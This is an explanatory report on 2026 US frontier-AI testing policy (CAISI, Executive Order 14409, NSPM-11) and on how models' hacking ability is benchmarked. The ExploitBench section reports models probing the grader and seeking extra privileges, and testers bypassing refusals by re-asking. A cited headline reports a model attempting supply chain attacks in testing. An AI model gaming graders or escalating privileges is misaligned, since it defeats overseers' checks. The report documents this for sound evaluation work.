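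The next day CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements allow CAISI to evaluate models before and after release and do related research with the companies. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) adds that developers may supply versions with their safeguards reduced or removed. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the earlier partnerships had been renegotiated to reflect Lutnick's directions and the action plan.

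Cybersecurity Dive described the plan as the government's most significant attempt so far to get ahead of security threats from powerful AI. It expanded coverage from two developers to five, but the kind of access was much the same as in 2024, and NIST still expected "voluntary product improvements" to result. CAISI could tell a company about alarming findings, but the agreements offered no obvious way to stop a release.

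Some outside groups wanted policy to go further. ARI's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), sent on May 11, praised Trump's reported intention to screen models before release. It argued that Mythos was a large enough advance to require moving from voluntary, developer-led oversight to something more structured.

### The postponed order

Trump was due to sign an executive order on Thursday, May 21, but postponed it a few hours before the announcement. CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* (2026) quotes his explanation, "because I didn't like certain aspects of it", and reports that he was worried about harming American companies in their competition with China.

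Several people described the draft to CyberScoop. Companies would voluntarily let the government study new models for 90 days before public release. The NSA would run classified evaluations. The Treasury would arrange for AI companies to share information with defenders of critical infrastructure. Security testers in industries such as finance and healthcare would also get access to the models. ONCD, CISA and NIST would help decide which models the scheme covered. CyberScoop's sources described no compulsory pre-clearance, so the White House had apparently chosen a milder course on that point before Trump objected.

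Public reporting only partly covers the argument inside the administration. Trump was the only official who openly criticised the draft. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) attributes the delay to industry concerns about overregulation. Neither outlet names an adviser who pressed him to sign or to refuse. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, had reportedly been pushed out as director of CAISI after four days, and Chris Fall took over. Axios gives no reason for Burns's removal, so the removal is weak evidence about the dispute over testing.

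A former federal official who had seen the draft and talked to people in the administration gave CyberScoop the best account of the case for it. The official said that earlier testing by intelligence agencies had involved "a lot of hand holding" by the companies, which explained what they expected their models to do, and that officials now felt ready to examine models themselves. Independent testing would matter for a model like Mythos Preview, whose hacking skill came from general improvements, because testers who rely on the developer's expectations may miss abilities the developer did not expect.

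The same official said the White House did not think it was its job to forbid companies from building certain abilities, which is how it saw Biden's approach. But the official described its position as politically awkward, because it had come into office rejecting guardrails. It now wanted to test models and add guardrails, and had no other word for them.

Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on June 2. It changed the government's window to up to 30 days. It also rules out reading its section on frontier models as authority for a compulsory licensing or preclearance system. A smaller change gave the civilian testers a firmer role by having the Commerce Department act through NIST's director. According to Washington Technology, the initial draft that Politico had described did not include the wording about NIST's director.

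Washington Technology saw the shorter window as a concession to industry, and it probably was, but the 90-day and 30-day windows are not directly comparable. CyberScoop described the 90 days as running up to public release. In the official text published by the Federal Register, the 30 days run up to when a developer plans to give the model to other trusted partners, which may be long before public release.

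Anthropic announced the restricted release of Mythos Preview to its partners on April 7 and made a model of the same class generally available on June 9. Under the signed order's timetable, the government could have had access from March 8, 93 days before the general release. The signed order might therefore allow about as much time as the draft when a developer gives partners a long head start, but it would allow much less when the public release comes soon after the partner release.

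### Did policy reverse, or did it narrow?

Journalists mostly described these months as a reversal. The Star called it a policy shift, Axios a sharp change, and CyberScoop a stark pivot. They had good reason, since Trump had begun his term by revoking a presidential order on dangerous AI capabilities and seventeen months later signed one that overlaps with it. The Congressional Research Service notes that some of the tasks in the two orders are similar. For example, Biden told the Defense and Homeland Security departments to run pilot projects that used AI to find and fix vulnerabilities in government systems, and Trump's order also promotes AI tools for defending them. Trump went further than Biden on access to the models. Biden's executive order had asked for reports, and he had left access to a memorandum and the institute's agreements. Trump put access into an executive order and let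 the NSA's director decide which models it covers.

But the sequence of events better fits a narrowing of policy from general AI safety to security, especially cyber security. CAISI kept testing after it was renamed, and the White House asked it to evaluate frontier models for cyber risks more than eight months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Over the same period, civil rights and freedom of expression dropped out of the testers' instructions. The Congressional Research Service sees a similar shift, from AI safety under Biden's order to AI security under Trump's. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy thinks the administration is governing AI mainly through existing cyber, national security and procurement policy, without creating a regulatory regime for it.

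CAISI's focus narrowed less than the White House's. Its duties still include biological and chemical risks, and it still compares American models with foreign ones. The White House's June order defines the models it covers by their cyber capabilities alone.

The administration's language about regulation hardly changed. In the opening sentence of the June order, Trump partly credits America's lead in AI to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". He then praises himself for removing the constraints that Biden had placed on developers. The reporting duty, the main part of the testing system that he removed in January 2025, did not return.

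"Reversal" therefore fairly describes the change in how much attention the White House paid to testing and how openly it was willing to involve the NSA, but not what the documents required of developers, since Trump's order asked them to volunteer what they were already volunteering to CAISI. The narrowing view is weakest where it claims that opposition to regulation survived intact. The Congressional Research Service notes that by July 2026 the administration had also required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, a stronger intervention than any that Biden's order had provided for.

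## What does the June 2026 executive order set up?

Executive Order 14409 has five sections, and only Section 3, which is about 300 words long, deals with testing AI models before release. In it, Trump gave three departments 60 days, until August 1, 2026, to build a classified test of models' hacking ability and design a voluntary scheme through which developers could let the government examine their most capable models. Most of the rest of the order is about defending computer systems, including the vulnerability clearinghouse that the Treasury was to form.

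### Who does the work, and who decides

In the official Federal Register text, the three leads are the Treasury, the Defense Department (acting through the NSA's director) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through CISA's director). They must consult the White House chief of staff (acting through the National Cyber Director), the president's science and technology adviser, and the Commerce Department (acting through NIST's director). The order therefore gives only an advisory role to NIST, whose unit CAISI had the longest public record of testing models for the US government.

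A benchmark is a set of scored tasks that lets testers compare models. The three leads must "develop and maintain" a benchmarking process for advanced cyber capabilities and determine the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The process is classified, and officials share its assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". Secrecy keeps the tasks out of training data and protects the NSA's unpublished methods, but it prevents developers from checking their own models against the threshold. The law firm Cooley's summary, *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models*, contrasts this classified process with the European Union's AI Act, whose criteria for sorting systems by risk are public.

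The main power belongs to the NSA's director. Right after describing the threshold, the order says that "such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA". Read literally, this lets the director set the threshold. Cooley's lawyers take it to mean that the director decides which individual models are covered, as do Rosen and O'Brien in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI*, a collection of comments from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The Federation of American Scientists thinks the director does both. The practical difference is small, because whoever sets a secret threshold largely decides which models it covers. The NSA's director must consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA's director and others in the Defense Department, but does not need their agreement. Neither NIST nor the Treasury is on that list, although the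 Treasury is one of the three leads.

Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, objected that a developer has no say in whether its model is covered. "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label," he wrote in a post quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). He is right that the text does not require the developer's consent to a designation. But the NSA cannot run its benchmark on an unreleased model without access to it, so a developer that withholds access can probably avoid the label until release. Section 3 also attaches no duty to the label itself.

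Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Just Security, a legal analysis site, argues that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement anyway, because the order invokes no statute that would support one. Biden, by contrast, had used the Defense Production Act for his reporting rules. The disclaimer covers only Section 3, so it does not limit officials' powers under other laws. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used one such power to apply export controls to Anthropic's models, as the Center for American Progress describes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

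### One model's path through the scheme

Suppose a developer called Tamarack is finishing a model that builds exploits about as well as Mythos Preview did. Tamarack plans to give it to a group of banks and software makers on November 16 and to the public on January 11.

In September, Tamarack asks the government whether the model is likely to count as a covered frontier model. It can ask while the model is still in development. The order does not say which office to contact.

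Officials then run the classified benchmark and compare the result with the threshold. The order provides for government access to models that are already covered, but nobody can tell whether a model is covered without testing it or seeing someone else's results. Tamarack might lend officials an early version, or they might rely on the company's own tests. The order does not specify which, or whether time spent on the assessment counts towards the 30 days.

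The NSA's director consults the other officials and designates the model. Tamarack then gives the government access from October 17, 30 days before the banks are due to receive the model. Besides protections for the company's secrets, the order calls for requirements on how the government may use the model, but leaves them to the framework. These requirements matter a good deal when one of the testers is a spy agency, since they would determine whether the NSA could try the model on a foreign network during those 30 days or only examine it.

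Meanwhile, Tamarack and the government choose the trusted partners together. The stated aims are to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Another part of the order directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate", so the partners might include some organisations like these.

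The partners receive the model on November 16 and the public receives it on January 11. The order does not require Tamarack to get approval for either release. Tamarack could have declined to cooperate at any stage, by not approaching the government, by refusing it access or by choosing its partners on its own.

### Thirty days before what?

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's planned release "to other trusted partners". The word "other" suggests that the drafters also saw the government as a trusted partner, and as the one that gets access first. News reports often give public release as the end point instead. Breaking Defense described early access for agencies and trusted partners together, for 30 days "prior to publication". *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes tests before models reach "the wider world".

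If the 30 days were mistakenly counted back from public release, the government's access to Tamarack's model would begin on December 12, almost four weeks after the banks got it, instead of on October 17, before they did. If Tamarack released the model to everyone without giving it to partners first, the text would provide no date to count from, though officials would presumably use the public release date.

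Thirty days is also a maximum. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser who reportedly led the opposition to the 90-day draft, welcomed the change because he thought it would let companies take part without delaying their releases. That is plausible if a developer spends the same month on its own final checks. Theo Bearman, a contributor to Rosen and O'Brien's collection, worries that the testers will not have enough time. He points out that outside evaluators who work with AI companies have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time allowed, and he favours longer access.

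### What the order leaves open

The order sets no threshold and doesn't list the factors for setting one. The Congressional Research Service warns that coverage could have gaps if the criteria are narrow or developers decline to take part. Because the designation depends on cyber ability alone, it would exclude a model that had mediocre hacking skills but could help someone make a biological weapon. Bearman wants the designation to take account of such dangers. CAISI can still examine them under its own agreements with developers, so federal testing as a whole may not have the same gap.

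Models that a company never releases are a harder case. Joe O'Brien notes that developers use their most capable models internally first, often long before release, and may never release some of them. The order lets a developer ask about any model under development, but the 30 days depend on a planned release to partners. If Tamarack kept its model in-house to speed up its own research, that release would never happen. Someone might still steal the model, or it might do damage inside the company.

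The order also attaches no consequence to a bad result. If testers found on November 10 that Tamarack's model could take over a hospital network unaided, Section 3 would not require the company to delay release, fix anything or warn anyone. Bearman asked for the framework to set clear expectations for how companies should act on findings before releasing a model more widely. Without them, the government has to rely on persuasion or other laws.

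The order gives developers no way to appeal a designation and no procedure for removing the label once ordinary models have caught up. Under Section 5, the order also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. If an official leaked Tamarack's secrets, the company would have to sue under another law or any agreement it had signed.

The order provides no new money and makes all its tasks "subject to the availability of appropriations". The Congressional Research Service found it unclear what resources the agencies would have for technical work such as the benchmark, and which organisations should do it. Repeated testing of frontier models takes skilled staff and a lot of computing power, and Bearman doubts that government evaluators can keep up alone. He suggests also giving access to qualified outside testers, since the order does not appear to give them a role.

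### The framework that the White House kept private

The framework was supposed to answer at least some of these questions. On August 3 a White House official said it had been finished by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, and many observers had expected to read the framework. The official said the government does not have to broadcast a document just because it is unclassified. CBS News reported on September 10 that the framework was still unpublished.

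In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could affect Britain, whose AI Security Institute relies on voluntary access to developers' models.

Much of the documentary evidence comes from a lawsuit. The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August, and on September 1 it sued ONCD, the Commerce and Treasury departments and the White House science office, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month about producing documents, but in November The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government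 had declined to hand over the key ones.

The refusal letter, dated October 30, came with an index describing each record the government was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises it. The index lists 30 records totalling 60 pages:

- the framework itself, a seven-page document dated July 31 and called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models";
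- a seven-page draft executive order dated May 24, which the government identified as its record on the legal authority for the framework and the clearinghouse;
- 28 messages to AI developers, dated June 25 to September 17, naming trusted partners "cleared for pre-release access to a covered model".

The 28 messages are the most informative because they indicate that officials were treating at least one model as covered, and were clearing partners for it, more than five weeks before the date on the framework. The government said the names came from confidential customer lists sent to ONCD, the White House cyber office, which seems to do more in practice than the order's word "consultation" implies. The earliest message is dated the day before OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 for partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. The timing suggests a connection, but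 the index does not name the companies or the models. It also does not show whether any agency received the 30 days of access.

The government withheld the framework partly under the national security exemption, which applies to classified information. That is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Perhaps officials classified some of the document later, or the official's remark was imprecise. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons. Secrecy also seems to be growing on the civilian side. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cites reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its test findings.

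### What anonymous sources add

Accounts of the framework's contents rely mostly on anonymous sources. Three of them told Axios that only participating companies would see the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). White House staff went through the document with companies on August 4. These included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

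OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already commented jointly on a draft. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), relaying Politico's reporting, adds that they asked to continue A/B testing without government interference. In an A/B test, a company gives different versions of a product to different users and compares the results. The White House reportedly agreed. Developers constantly produce new versions of a model, and sending each one to the government for a month would make ordinary development very slow. But if the exemption is broad, some users could try a powerful version before officials have seen it. At that stage, the White House was still deciding what NIST and CISA would do in the evaluations.

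The programme leaves out open-weight models, according to several outlets (e.g. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Defense One reported that the White House had told major developers about the exclusion in August. The order itself makes no such exception, and its definition of a covered model would fit an open-weight model with enough hacking ability. But the exclusion suits the administration's trade policy. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, wants the whole world to adopt American open-source AI, according to *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026).

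For security, however, it seems backwards. A developer can add filters to a closed model, or withdraw it, after a worrying test. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is out, so only a test before release could prevent harm. The NSA can download an open-weight model and test it without anyone's permission, but by then attackers can download it too.

In December, VandeHei reported, without naming sources, that the NSA scrutinises unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down. He also reported that the administration had asked developers to pause their work on mathematics that could help to break encryption. Two days later, the NSA denied slowing AI, according to Barrett (2026) in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*. But DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, noted that the agency did not say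 whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow this research. The agency could deny slowing AI even if it had made such a request, because pausing one line of research is different from holding back a model.

### What "access to all the models" could mean

The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency wanted access to all the models. Defense One pointed out that access could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy inside a government system, or receiving one for security testing. Kosiba did not say which companies the NSA was talking to, or whether any of them had given it an unreleased model, so his remarks did not establish that the pre-release programme was fully working.

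Kosiba also wants more access than Section 3 offers. The section offers the government access only to covered models, for a limited time and with the developer's agreement. An agency that wants every model, for daily work as well as testing, has to buy or negotiate access to most of them. Trump dealt with that kind of access in a separate document.

### What NSPM-11 adds

On June 5, three days after signing the order, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). It is addressed mainly to the "national security enterprise", meaning the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and others that use national security systems. While the order treats frontier models mainly as something to test and defend against, the memorandum treats them mainly as equipment that soldiers and intelligence officers need quickly.

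The order's instructions on protecting developers had a deadline of October 3. Besides the staged attacks and help with vetting mentioned earlier, the White House text suggests sharing threat intelligence, doing security research that companies could not manage alone, and giving developers technical support like the support defence contractors receive. It singles out "malicious distillation attacks", in which a rival collects a model's answers in bulk and trains its own model to imitate them. Guards and locked server rooms do not prevent these attacks, because the rival does not need to break into a data centre. Companies can choose whether to join the partnerships. In December DiMolfetta reported that the NSA was working with AI companies against foreign spying, which fits the order's instructions.

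The memorandum directs agencies to make the most advanced models available to national security staff "without delay" and to buy from several suppliers. It also requires that no company be able to switch off, weaken or materially change an AI system these agencies depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies. They may grant exceptions of up to a year for purposes including testing and evaluation, so a developer could lose its defence contracts and still have its models tested.

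These rules respond to a fear that a supplier might cut off the government in a crisis. Within weeks, the government's own actions cut off some of its access. Defense One reports that parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during the dispute over the administration's export controls on Anthropic.

The memorandum also gave the NSA's director and the director of national intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security work. These methods seem to have a different purpose from the order's benchmark, which measures how well a model can hack. An agency that wants a model to sort intercepted messages, for example, needs to know whether the model is reliable and whether an enemy could tamper with it. The two sets of tests could share staff and equipment, and the memorandum calls for plans for an AI test range.

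A short clause in NSPM-11 rescinds Biden's NSM-25, which had given testing roles to both the civilian AI Safety Institute and the NSA. The executive order provides a new basis for the NSA's role, but nothing in NSPM-11 replaces the institute's. The memorandum is not addressed to the commerce secretary and does not mention NIST or CAISI. CAISI kept its agreements with developers and the duties that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had given it in 2025, but those duties now rested on his statement rather than a president's instruction.

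## How is a model's hacking ability measured, and how reliable are the results?

The hacking benchmark under Executive Order 14409 is classified, but UK AISI, CAISI and academic researchers publicly describe their own tests, which are of three main kinds. Narrow tasks check one skill at a time. Exploit-development benchmarks measure how far a model gets in turning a known flaw into a working attack. Cyber ranges test whether a model can carry an attack through a whole network.

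### Narrow tasks

Most narrow tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, a format that comes from hacking contests. The testers build a small system with a security weakness and hide a short string of text, the flag, where only a successful attacker could read it. They might set up an online shop with a faulty login page and put the flag in the administrator's account. The model gets the shop's address and a command line. It succeeds if it submits the correct flag, which a computer can check automatically.

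UK AISI has 96 narrow tasks that test skills such as web attacks, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). It uses 70 of them for comparisons over time, according to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Eighteen of the 70 suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit an apprentice, 19 suit a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and eight need an expert with ten years or more. Each model gets five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

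The institute also uses the results to calculate a model's "time horizon", which is how long a task can be, in human working time, before the model's success rate drops below 80%. It has timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and relies on expert estimates for the rest. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a time horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the time horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. However, few of the tasks are still hard enough to test the best models. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt.

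A narrow task leaves out most of what an intruder has to do, such as moving between machines and staying unnoticed. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) gives this as a reason for the institute's move towards simulated networks. Public capture-the-flag challenges were too simple and unrealistic, and they rarely included the monitoring a real company would have.

Narrow tests remained a quick way to compare models. In November 2025 CAISI used two public ones, CVE-Bench and Cybench, to test Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The model solved 40% of Cybench tasks, compared with 73.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 eight months later, CAISI used harder tests.

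### Exploit-development benchmarks

A pass-or-fail puzzle can't show how close a model came to succeeding. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides the work of building an exploit into 16 milestones and checks each one separately. The benchmark consists of 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript and WebAssembly code from web pages in Chrome and related browsers. Google has patched all 41, but they are hard to exploit, and a Google contest offers $10,000 per flaw to the first researcher to submit a working exploit.

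For each flaw, the model receives V8's source code from just before the fix, a short description of the problem and the fix itself. It therefore doesn't have to find the flaw, much like an attacker studying a newly published patch. It can rebuild V8, run it, examine it with standard debugging tools and submit any number of attempts to an automatic grader within 300 turns, each with one round of reasoning and one action. Lee and Brumley capped turns instead of money or hours because prices and server speeds differ widely between companies. They ran each model three times on each flaw and combined the best results.

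The 16 milestones fall into five stages:

1. run the faulty lines of code;
2. trigger the flaw, for example by crashing the program;
3. gain some control over memory inside V8's sandbox, an enclosure that limits the damage a flaw can do;
4. read or change memory outside the sandbox, or learn where parts of the program are stored;
5. take over the program and run code of the attacker's choice.

Security specialists call the last of these arbitrary code execution.

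The grader ignores the model's own report of success. To test whether an exploit can read memory outside the sandbox, for instance, the grader puts a random number there and checks whether the exploit can fetch it. It does this three times with different numbers and gives credit only if the exploit works every time. Lee and Brumley audited 615 runs and found 429 submissions containing memory addresses that the model had guessed or copied from an earlier attempt, and 19 cases in which a model had probed the grading system or tried to gain extra privileges on the machine. None of these earned credit.

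In the main test, Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 18 of the 41 flaws. None of the eight publicly available models achieved it on any flaw, although GPT-5.5 succeeded on one when it used OpenAI's own coding tool.

These scores don't measure how often a model could break into a computer. A criminal would also need an exploit that works when the exact browser version is uncertain, gets past security software and keeps access to the machine afterwards. Lee and Brumley didn't grade any of this, and they warn against reading their scores as a rate of successful attacks.

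### Cyber ranges

UK AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 computers in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to steal data from a protected internal database. The steps include mapping the network, stealing passwords or other credentials, exploiting flaws, and moving from machine to machine. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the whole task.

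*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual set-up. A simple program lets the model alternate between reasoning and running commands. The model works on Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools, and has some extra security tools. It may use up to 100 million tokens. No model can process that much text at once, so the software condenses earlier parts of the record during the run. Testers count how many steps the model completes and whether it reaches the end. At list prices, a full-length run with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85.

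The range leaves out the initial break-in. It also has no defenders or defensive software, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. The designers built in a route to the database, so one is certain to exist.

### Getting the most out of a model

A low score may mean that a model lacks a skill, or that the testers failed to bring it out. Testers use the term elicitation for the work of bringing out a model's skills, which includes choosing the prompts, tools, time and computing budget they give it. On a benchmark of software engineering tasks, the UK AI Security Institute found that in late 2024 the best scaffolds (the software around a model that lets it use tools and divide up its work) raised average success by almost 40% compared with a minimal set-up. The difference had shrunk by the institute's most recent tests.

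The same test setup can help one model and hurt another. Lee and Brumley tried a version of their test in which the software prompted the model to submit its work, warned it when few turns remained and told it to continue if it stopped early. With this setup, GPT-5.5 gained control inside the sandbox on 22 flaws, up from 13. Gemini 3.1 Pro's count fell from 16 to eight, partly because technical failures ended more of its runs. A tester with a week to test an unfamiliar model may not find out which setup suits it.

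Testers also switch off safeguards so that they don't mistake a refusal for a lack of skill. This may hardly be necessary for models whose parameters are public. DeepSeek V4-Pro, for example, sometimes refused UK AISI's reverse engineering tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. For American commercial models, the developer has to disable filters specifically for the tests.

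### Mythos Preview in April 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview before Anthropic released it to partners. AISI reported that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt at this level, 20 times the budget in its long-term comparisons. The score may depend on very few tasks. If AISI used the eight expert tasks in its 70-task set, each would account for 12.5 percentage points.

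Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. It was still making progress when it reached the 100-million-token limit, so the institute expected that a higher limit would have raised its score.

The model failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck on the network's ordinary office computers, so the failure is weak evidence about whether it could sabotage machinery.

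A few weeks later Anthropic gave the institute a newer version of the model under the same name. It finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. Developers keep training and adjusting a model after they announce it, so a test result can go out of date even when they release no new product.

The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, once someone had given it access. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

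### Kimi K3 in July 2026

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to let anyone download its parameters by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI tested it together, and CAISI (2026) published their preliminary assessment on July 23. They compared Kimi K3 with the leading American models and with GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model for hacking as of June.

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
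|---|---|---|---|
| Overall ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | well above Kimi K3 |
| Full code execution on ExploitBench | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Completed runs on The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | – | up to 7 of 10 |

Kimi K3's overall score of 32% must include credit for partial progress, such as triggering a flaw or gaining some control over memory, because the model fully exploited none of the flaws. A news report could accurately give either figure alone, but the model would sound more dangerous in a report that mentioned only the 32% than in one that mentioned only the lack of full exploits.

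The more worrying result came from the range The Last Ones, which Kimi K3 finished once. CAISI concluded from this that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, almost the same conclusion UK AISI had reached about Mythos Preview in April. No model had finished the range before that spring, but by July four publicly released closed models had also done so.

The testers also combined scores from several benchmarks into one scale of hacking ability, on which a 400-point increase means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model has even odds of solving a task, a model 400 points higher has odds of ten to one, or a 91% chance. Kimi K3's position is less certain than the others' because it is based only on ExploitBench. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the two bodies could run.

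The comparison between Chinese and American models is a fair measure of ability but not of what a customer would get, because the testers had the American models' filters disabled. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks, so a member of the public could get roughly the performance the testers saw from that model.

### How much can 41 flaws and ten runs show?

A model that scores zero may still succeed on other attempts. If Kimi K3 had a true chance *p* of fully exploiting a flaw like these, and the 41 attempts were independent, its chance of failing every time would be (1 − *p*)⁴¹. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 7%, so by the usual statistical standard, 0 of 41 is compatible with any true rate up to about 7%. A model that succeeds 7% of the time would produce many working exploits against thousands of flaws.

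Ten runs on a range leave far more uncertainty. The following table gives the exact 95% intervals for several results on The Last Ones.

| Model | Completed runs | Compatible true success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
| Mythos Preview (first version) and GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 each | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview (newer version) | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
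| Best result known in July 2026 | 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% |

Kimi K3 finished the range once in 10 runs, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from almost zero to nearly half. The first version of Mythos Preview finished three times in 10, but these runs are too few to show that it is better than Kimi K3. If the two models' four successes were distributed at random among their 20 runs, Kimi K3 would get one or none about 29% of the time. The best model finished seven times in 10. The same calculation for that model and Kimi K3 gives about 1%, so the gap between them is probably real.

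The average number of steps completed gives more information, because even failed runs show how far the model got. But one hard step can lower the average of a model that is good at everything else, because a model stuck on step 17 never gets to try step 18.

The calculation for 0 of 41 assumed that the attempts were independent, but they are not, because all 41 flaws are in V8. If a model can't overcome an obstacle common to all of them, it will fail every time, and the later failures add little evidence to the first. V8's sandbox seems to have been such an obstacle. In Lee and Brumley's main test, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained some control inside the sandbox on 16 flaws, Opus 4.7 on 12 and Sonnet 4.6 on ten, but none of them escaped the sandbox on any flaw.

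Statisticians can estimate how much information is lost to this similarity. If results on tasks from the same program have a correlation of ρ, then *n* of these tasks provide about as much information about software in general as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. If the correlation were 0.1, a mild value chosen only for illustration, the 41 flaws would be worth about eight independent tasks, and the upper limit on Kimi K3's true success rate would rise from 7% to roughly 31%.

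Resampling deals with part of this problem. To see how much its time horizon estimates vary, UK AISI draws random samples of tasks, then of the attempts at each task, and repeats this 1,000 times. This prevents five attempts at one task from counting as five different tasks. But resampling from V8 flaws can't show how a model would do against Windows or a hospital's database.

Even so, Kimi K3 did worse on V8 itself than the leading American models, which fully exploited about 20 of the same 41 flaws. If the models were equally able, a difference that large would arise by chance about once in a million times. This is strong evidence that Kimi K3 was worse at exploiting Chrome's engine in July 2026, but much weaker evidence of how it would do against other software.

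### Token caps, short deadlines and worn-out tests

UK AISI accepts that its 2.5-million-token cap understates what models can do. It keeps the cap to compare new models with old ones, and because recent models succeed so often without it that time horizons cannot be calculated. The cap makes sense for tracking progress, but the uncapped result is the relevant one for deciding whether a model is dangerous, since a well-funded attacker will not stop at 2.5 million tokens.

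Lee and Brumley answer the same criticism differently. They argue that their 300-turn limit was not what held models back, because most failures did not come from runs that used every turn. Models gave up or stalled with widely varying numbers of turns left, and Mythos Preview completed full exploits within the limit. They infer that the weaker models lacked the necessary reasoning, although a better set-up might have improved some of those models' results, as the nudges did with GPT-5.5.

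Deadlines also limit elicitation. The Kimi K3 assessment appeared one week after the model's release, and the testers called it preliminary and updated it on August 12. In its study of other open-weight models, UK AISI said it had not tried to tailor its set-up to them and had probably underestimated them slightly. These errors all make a model look weaker than it is, so testers should treat a poor result with more suspicion than a good one.

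ExploitBench was a useful test of the best models for about four months, until one reached a perfect score and the benchmark could no longer measure improvement. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% in September 2026. The previous OpenAI model had scored 78.5%, according to Alex Goryachev (2026).

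OpenAI therefore rebuilt the test with flaws from the previous three months, and the same model scored 39.0% on this version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The score may be lower because the newer flaws are harder, or because the model's training data included solutions to some of the original 41, which are public and have published explanations of how to exploit them. Lee and Brumley's random numbers prevent a model from passing by repeating an old answer word for word, but it could still use a memorised approach, and the two researchers do not claim to have ruled out memorisation.

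GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, a larger benchmark with 898 tasks. That leaves more room for improvement, but perhaps less than it seems. There were 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved before July 2026, and some of them turned out to be impossible because the flaw cannot be exploited. If all 198 were impossible, the highest possible score without cheating would be 78%.

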